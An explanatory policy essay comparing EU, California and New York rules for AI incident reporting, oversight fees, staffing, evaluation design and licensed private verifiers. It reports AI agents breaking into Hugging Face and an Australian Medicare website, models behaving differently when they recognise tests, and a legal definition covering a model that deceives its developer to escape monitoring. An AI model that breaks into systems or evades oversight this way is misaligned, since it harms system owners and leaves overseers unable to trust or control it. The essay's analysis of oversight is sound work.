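| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning of it |
| Most urgent cases | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for imminent danger to life | 24 hours, for imminent danger to life |
| Reports without an incident | On each advanced model before release | On each new model, and every three months on risks from the company's own use of its models | Same as California |

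The EU code requires the most detail, including a timeline, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California requires little more than the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of an advanced model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

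A tax authority can check a seller's invoice against the buyer's records. An AI oversight body could similarly check developers' incident reports against victims' reports, since California has to let the public report incidents too. If Hugging Face reported a break-in and no developer did, the mismatch would be like a purchase without a matching sale. But this works only if the victim notices the break-in and suspects an AI agent.

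Defining an incident is also harder than defining a sale. New York's law counts losing control of a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term it reserves for events involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian Medicare website caused no such harm, so a similar breach in New York would probably fall outside the law. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit such a case better, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

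A broader definition would catch more breaches, but staff would also have to read reports of trivial ones. A standard form with fixed fields for the model, its task, the system it entered and the time would let staff use software to sort the reports and start with the worst.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants developers to track and document relevant information continuously, because early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer notices it. The Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file one.

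Fines for not reporting may be too small to matter. New York can fine a large developer, defined as one with revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Acid Rain Program was stricter, because a power plant without data had to account for more pollution than it had probably emitted. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a US Senate bill from September 2026 would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If late reporting counted as a violation, a report 100 days late could cost $25 million.

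### Fees and staff

New York will make large AI developers pay for the office that oversees them, each in proportion to its size or activity, according to Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Such a fee removes one cause of delay at older institutions, which had to pay for tools from their own budgets while others got the benefits.

The fee could be small. If the EU AI Office employed the 160 people that Pour Demain has proposed, at €150,000 each per year, the total would be €24 million a year. Split equally among 30 companies, that would be €800,000 each, or 0.16% of revenue for a company with revenue of €500 million. Computing power for tests would cost extra.

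A regulator that can bill companies any amount has little reason to limit its requirements, which was part of the trouble with the Consolidated Audit Trail. If two or three developers pay most of the bill, the regulator may also hesitate to offend them. A legislature could reduce both risks by setting the fee formula in law and capping the total. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created an AI commission with the power to charge fees, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission* (2026). The law as passed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the commission and the fees, and appropriates no money for the work it assigns to a state agency.

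Eight think tanks have also asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That is fewer than Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), which argued that the same units should have over 200 staff by the end of 2025. With the 40 or so new posts due in 2027, the units would have about 111 people and need 49 more to reach 160 by 2030. AI Founders expects the current small team to enforce the rules mainly in response to complaints.

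Finding staff may be harder than paying them. Britain's AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and was free from much of the usual government bureaucracy, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Public bodies don't reduce the shortage by recruiting from one another. Surveys of financial authorities suggest that those with a dedicated unit tend to have more working tools, though the surveys can't show that the unit came first.

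Having few companies to supervise helps a great deal. A staff of 160 overseeing about 30 AI developers would have about five people per company, whereas Chicago had one inspector for every 400 restaurants.

### Why a dangerous ability is harder to recognise than a song

Song recognition software has to decide whether a station played a particular recording, and the question has a definite answer. Whether a model can hack into a hospital depends partly on how hard the evaluator tries. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably see it fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

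1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

An evaluator with a bigger budget would probably find an ability that one with a smaller budget had missed. To make results comparable, oversight bodies would have to agree on how many attempts, how much time and which tools evaluators get. Attackers would not keep to those limits, so a model that passes may still be dangerous.

Researchers have also found that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A restaurant may also clean up for an inspector, but the inspector can arrive unannounced. Surprise does not solve the problem for AI, because a model may recognise a test from the task itself. Oversight bodies could check for this by comparing test results with records of real use, but developers hold those records.

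New York's law partly accounts for this difference. Its definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the definition excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run such tests. But someone still has to notice deception outside a test, where there may be no evaluator looking for it.

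### Shared tests that wear out

Oversight bodies can share software more easily than staff. Other institutes already use Inspect, free software from AISI. It keeps the tasks, the scoring and the model under test separate, so an evaluator can replace one without rewriting the others.

The tasks themselves are harder to share, because companies may train their next models on public tasks, on purpose or by accident. For example, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to solve, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

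Leaked problems make a model look more capable than it is, while faulty tests make it look less capable. Keeping tasks secret prevents leaks, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the scoring. Oversight bodies could publish the software, exchange current tasks privately and release tasks they no longer use. Even then, if every institute relied on the same tasks, they would all miss the same dangers.

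### A new test for every model, or a system that lasts

Suppose developers release a new generation of models every six months, and one public body starts a separate project for each test. Another spends its first 20 months getting a legal right to standing access, hiring permanent staff and building a reusable test system. After that, it only has to replace test tasks that are no longer useful.

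| Step for each model tested | Separate project | Reusable system |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on access | 2 months | 0 |
| Buy equipment and services | 6 months | 0 |
| Recruit staff | 3 months | 0 |
| Build the test, or replace worn-out tasks | 4 months | 1 month |
| Run the test and report | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 16 months | 2 months |

Both bodies start on the day of a release. The first reports on that model in month 16, after developers have released two newer generations. It then turns to the newest model, released in month 12, and reports on it in month 32, when that model is 20 months old.

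The second body publishes its first report in month 22, six months after the first body does, and it covers a model from month 18. The second body's next two reports, in months 26 and 32, each cover a model only two months old. A minister who wanted quick results might well choose the first body's approach and regret it within three years.

The second body saves 14 months on each model, 11 of them on access, purchasing and recruitment. The first body could cut its total time to 11 months by doing all three at once. The second body's advantage depends on how quickly tasks wear out. If replacing them took six months, each report would take seven, and the body would fall behind the releases unless it prepared new tasks in advance.

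Standing access also has to continue through a dispute. AISI lost its access for only 17 days in 2026, but in this example, losing access for two months would double the time the second body needs to test a model.

### Private verifiers

Governments that lack experts could let private organisations do the testing. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for these organisations. In the system it describes, the government sets safety standards, licensed experts compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies take part to gain trust and legal clarity.

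The law leaves out part of that plan. Two weeks before the governor signed the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for the state to develop safety standards, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill. The state will therefore decide who is qualified to verify a model, but not how safe a model has to be. Companies can also skip verification, though they may still want it because a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

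The Business Software Alliance argued that the scheme was premature because methods for auditing AI are still developing and the bill did not require verifiers to have experience, accreditation or independently tested methods. Its members could face these audits, so it has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI, which the group lists as a member, supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

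The objection about competence is a good one, because a government label could make a weak test look reliable. The argument for waiting is less convincing unless critics say what would count as mature enough. The law gives the agency until January 2028 to develop its criteria, so the state has time to add stricter ones.

SB 813 lets a company pay its verifier as long as the payment does not depend on the result, but the company could still hire a more lenient verifier next time. A state agency could prevent this by assigning verifiers itself.

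Serious investigations are also expensive. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The company under investigation thus paid for much of the work. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and the two models might share blind spots. Twenty investigations a year on this scale would use $8 million of credits, which a fee could cover.

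California's timetable is slow for AI. A related law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029, more than two years after the governor signed it. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring yearly independent audits of major developers. Yearly audits can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but developers may release several models between audits.

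### Powers prepared before a crisis

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks partly because it had prepared for a year. When enforcement began, it already had a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead adviser on testing and a tool for complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Mätzler adds that the office opened a channel for whistleblowers. When OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed documents about their agents' break-ins, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

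But governments can prepare for the wrong crisis. The EU drafted its duties around the moment when a company puts a model on the market, while the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Zhang Ying (2026) points out in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The RAISE Act avoids some of this doubt because it applies to models developed or deployed in New York and requires reports on the risks of internal use.

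An agency can investigate AI companies without waiting for an AI law, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done. The FTC has long had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In the summer of 2026 it used this power to open an inquiry and subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic warned the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models.

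Using existing powers avoids waiting years for a new law, but the FTC's powers cover practices that harm or mislead consumers. They are better suited to checking whether a company kept its safety promises than to testing a model before release. An investigation also ends, so it can't replace regular reporting.

### Starting small and copying others

California and New York have both started with a narrow group, placing their heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The Acid Rain Program similarly began with the largest polluters. Each developer's report can also be understood on its own, unlike a broker's report to the audit trail.

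An oversight body could also start with a narrow test, such as whether a model can break into a practice network, where success is clear, and leave vaguer dangers such as manipulation until later. The risk is that people will treat a pass on the first test as proof that a model is safe in general.

Both limits could become outdated. Future models may need less computing power to reach the same abilities, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem. Once thousands of people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot report what it does, and oversight bodies lose the advantage of having few companies to oversee.

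Governments are already copying one another. New York adopted California's requirements for companies' safety frameworks and transparency reports, along with its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study, due in November 2026, before deciding whether to set up its own scheme for licensing verifiers. Christoph reports that the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that is developing common methods for testing models.

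A federal law could end this experimenting early. According to the software company Airia, a draft by US representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require audits by state-licensed verifiers but, for three years, override the duties that states impose on developers. Developers have a reasonable case for a single set of rules, because they now face a different deadline in each jurisdiction. But if one incident had to be reported to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, the two states could compare the reports and learn how much less accurate the faster one was.
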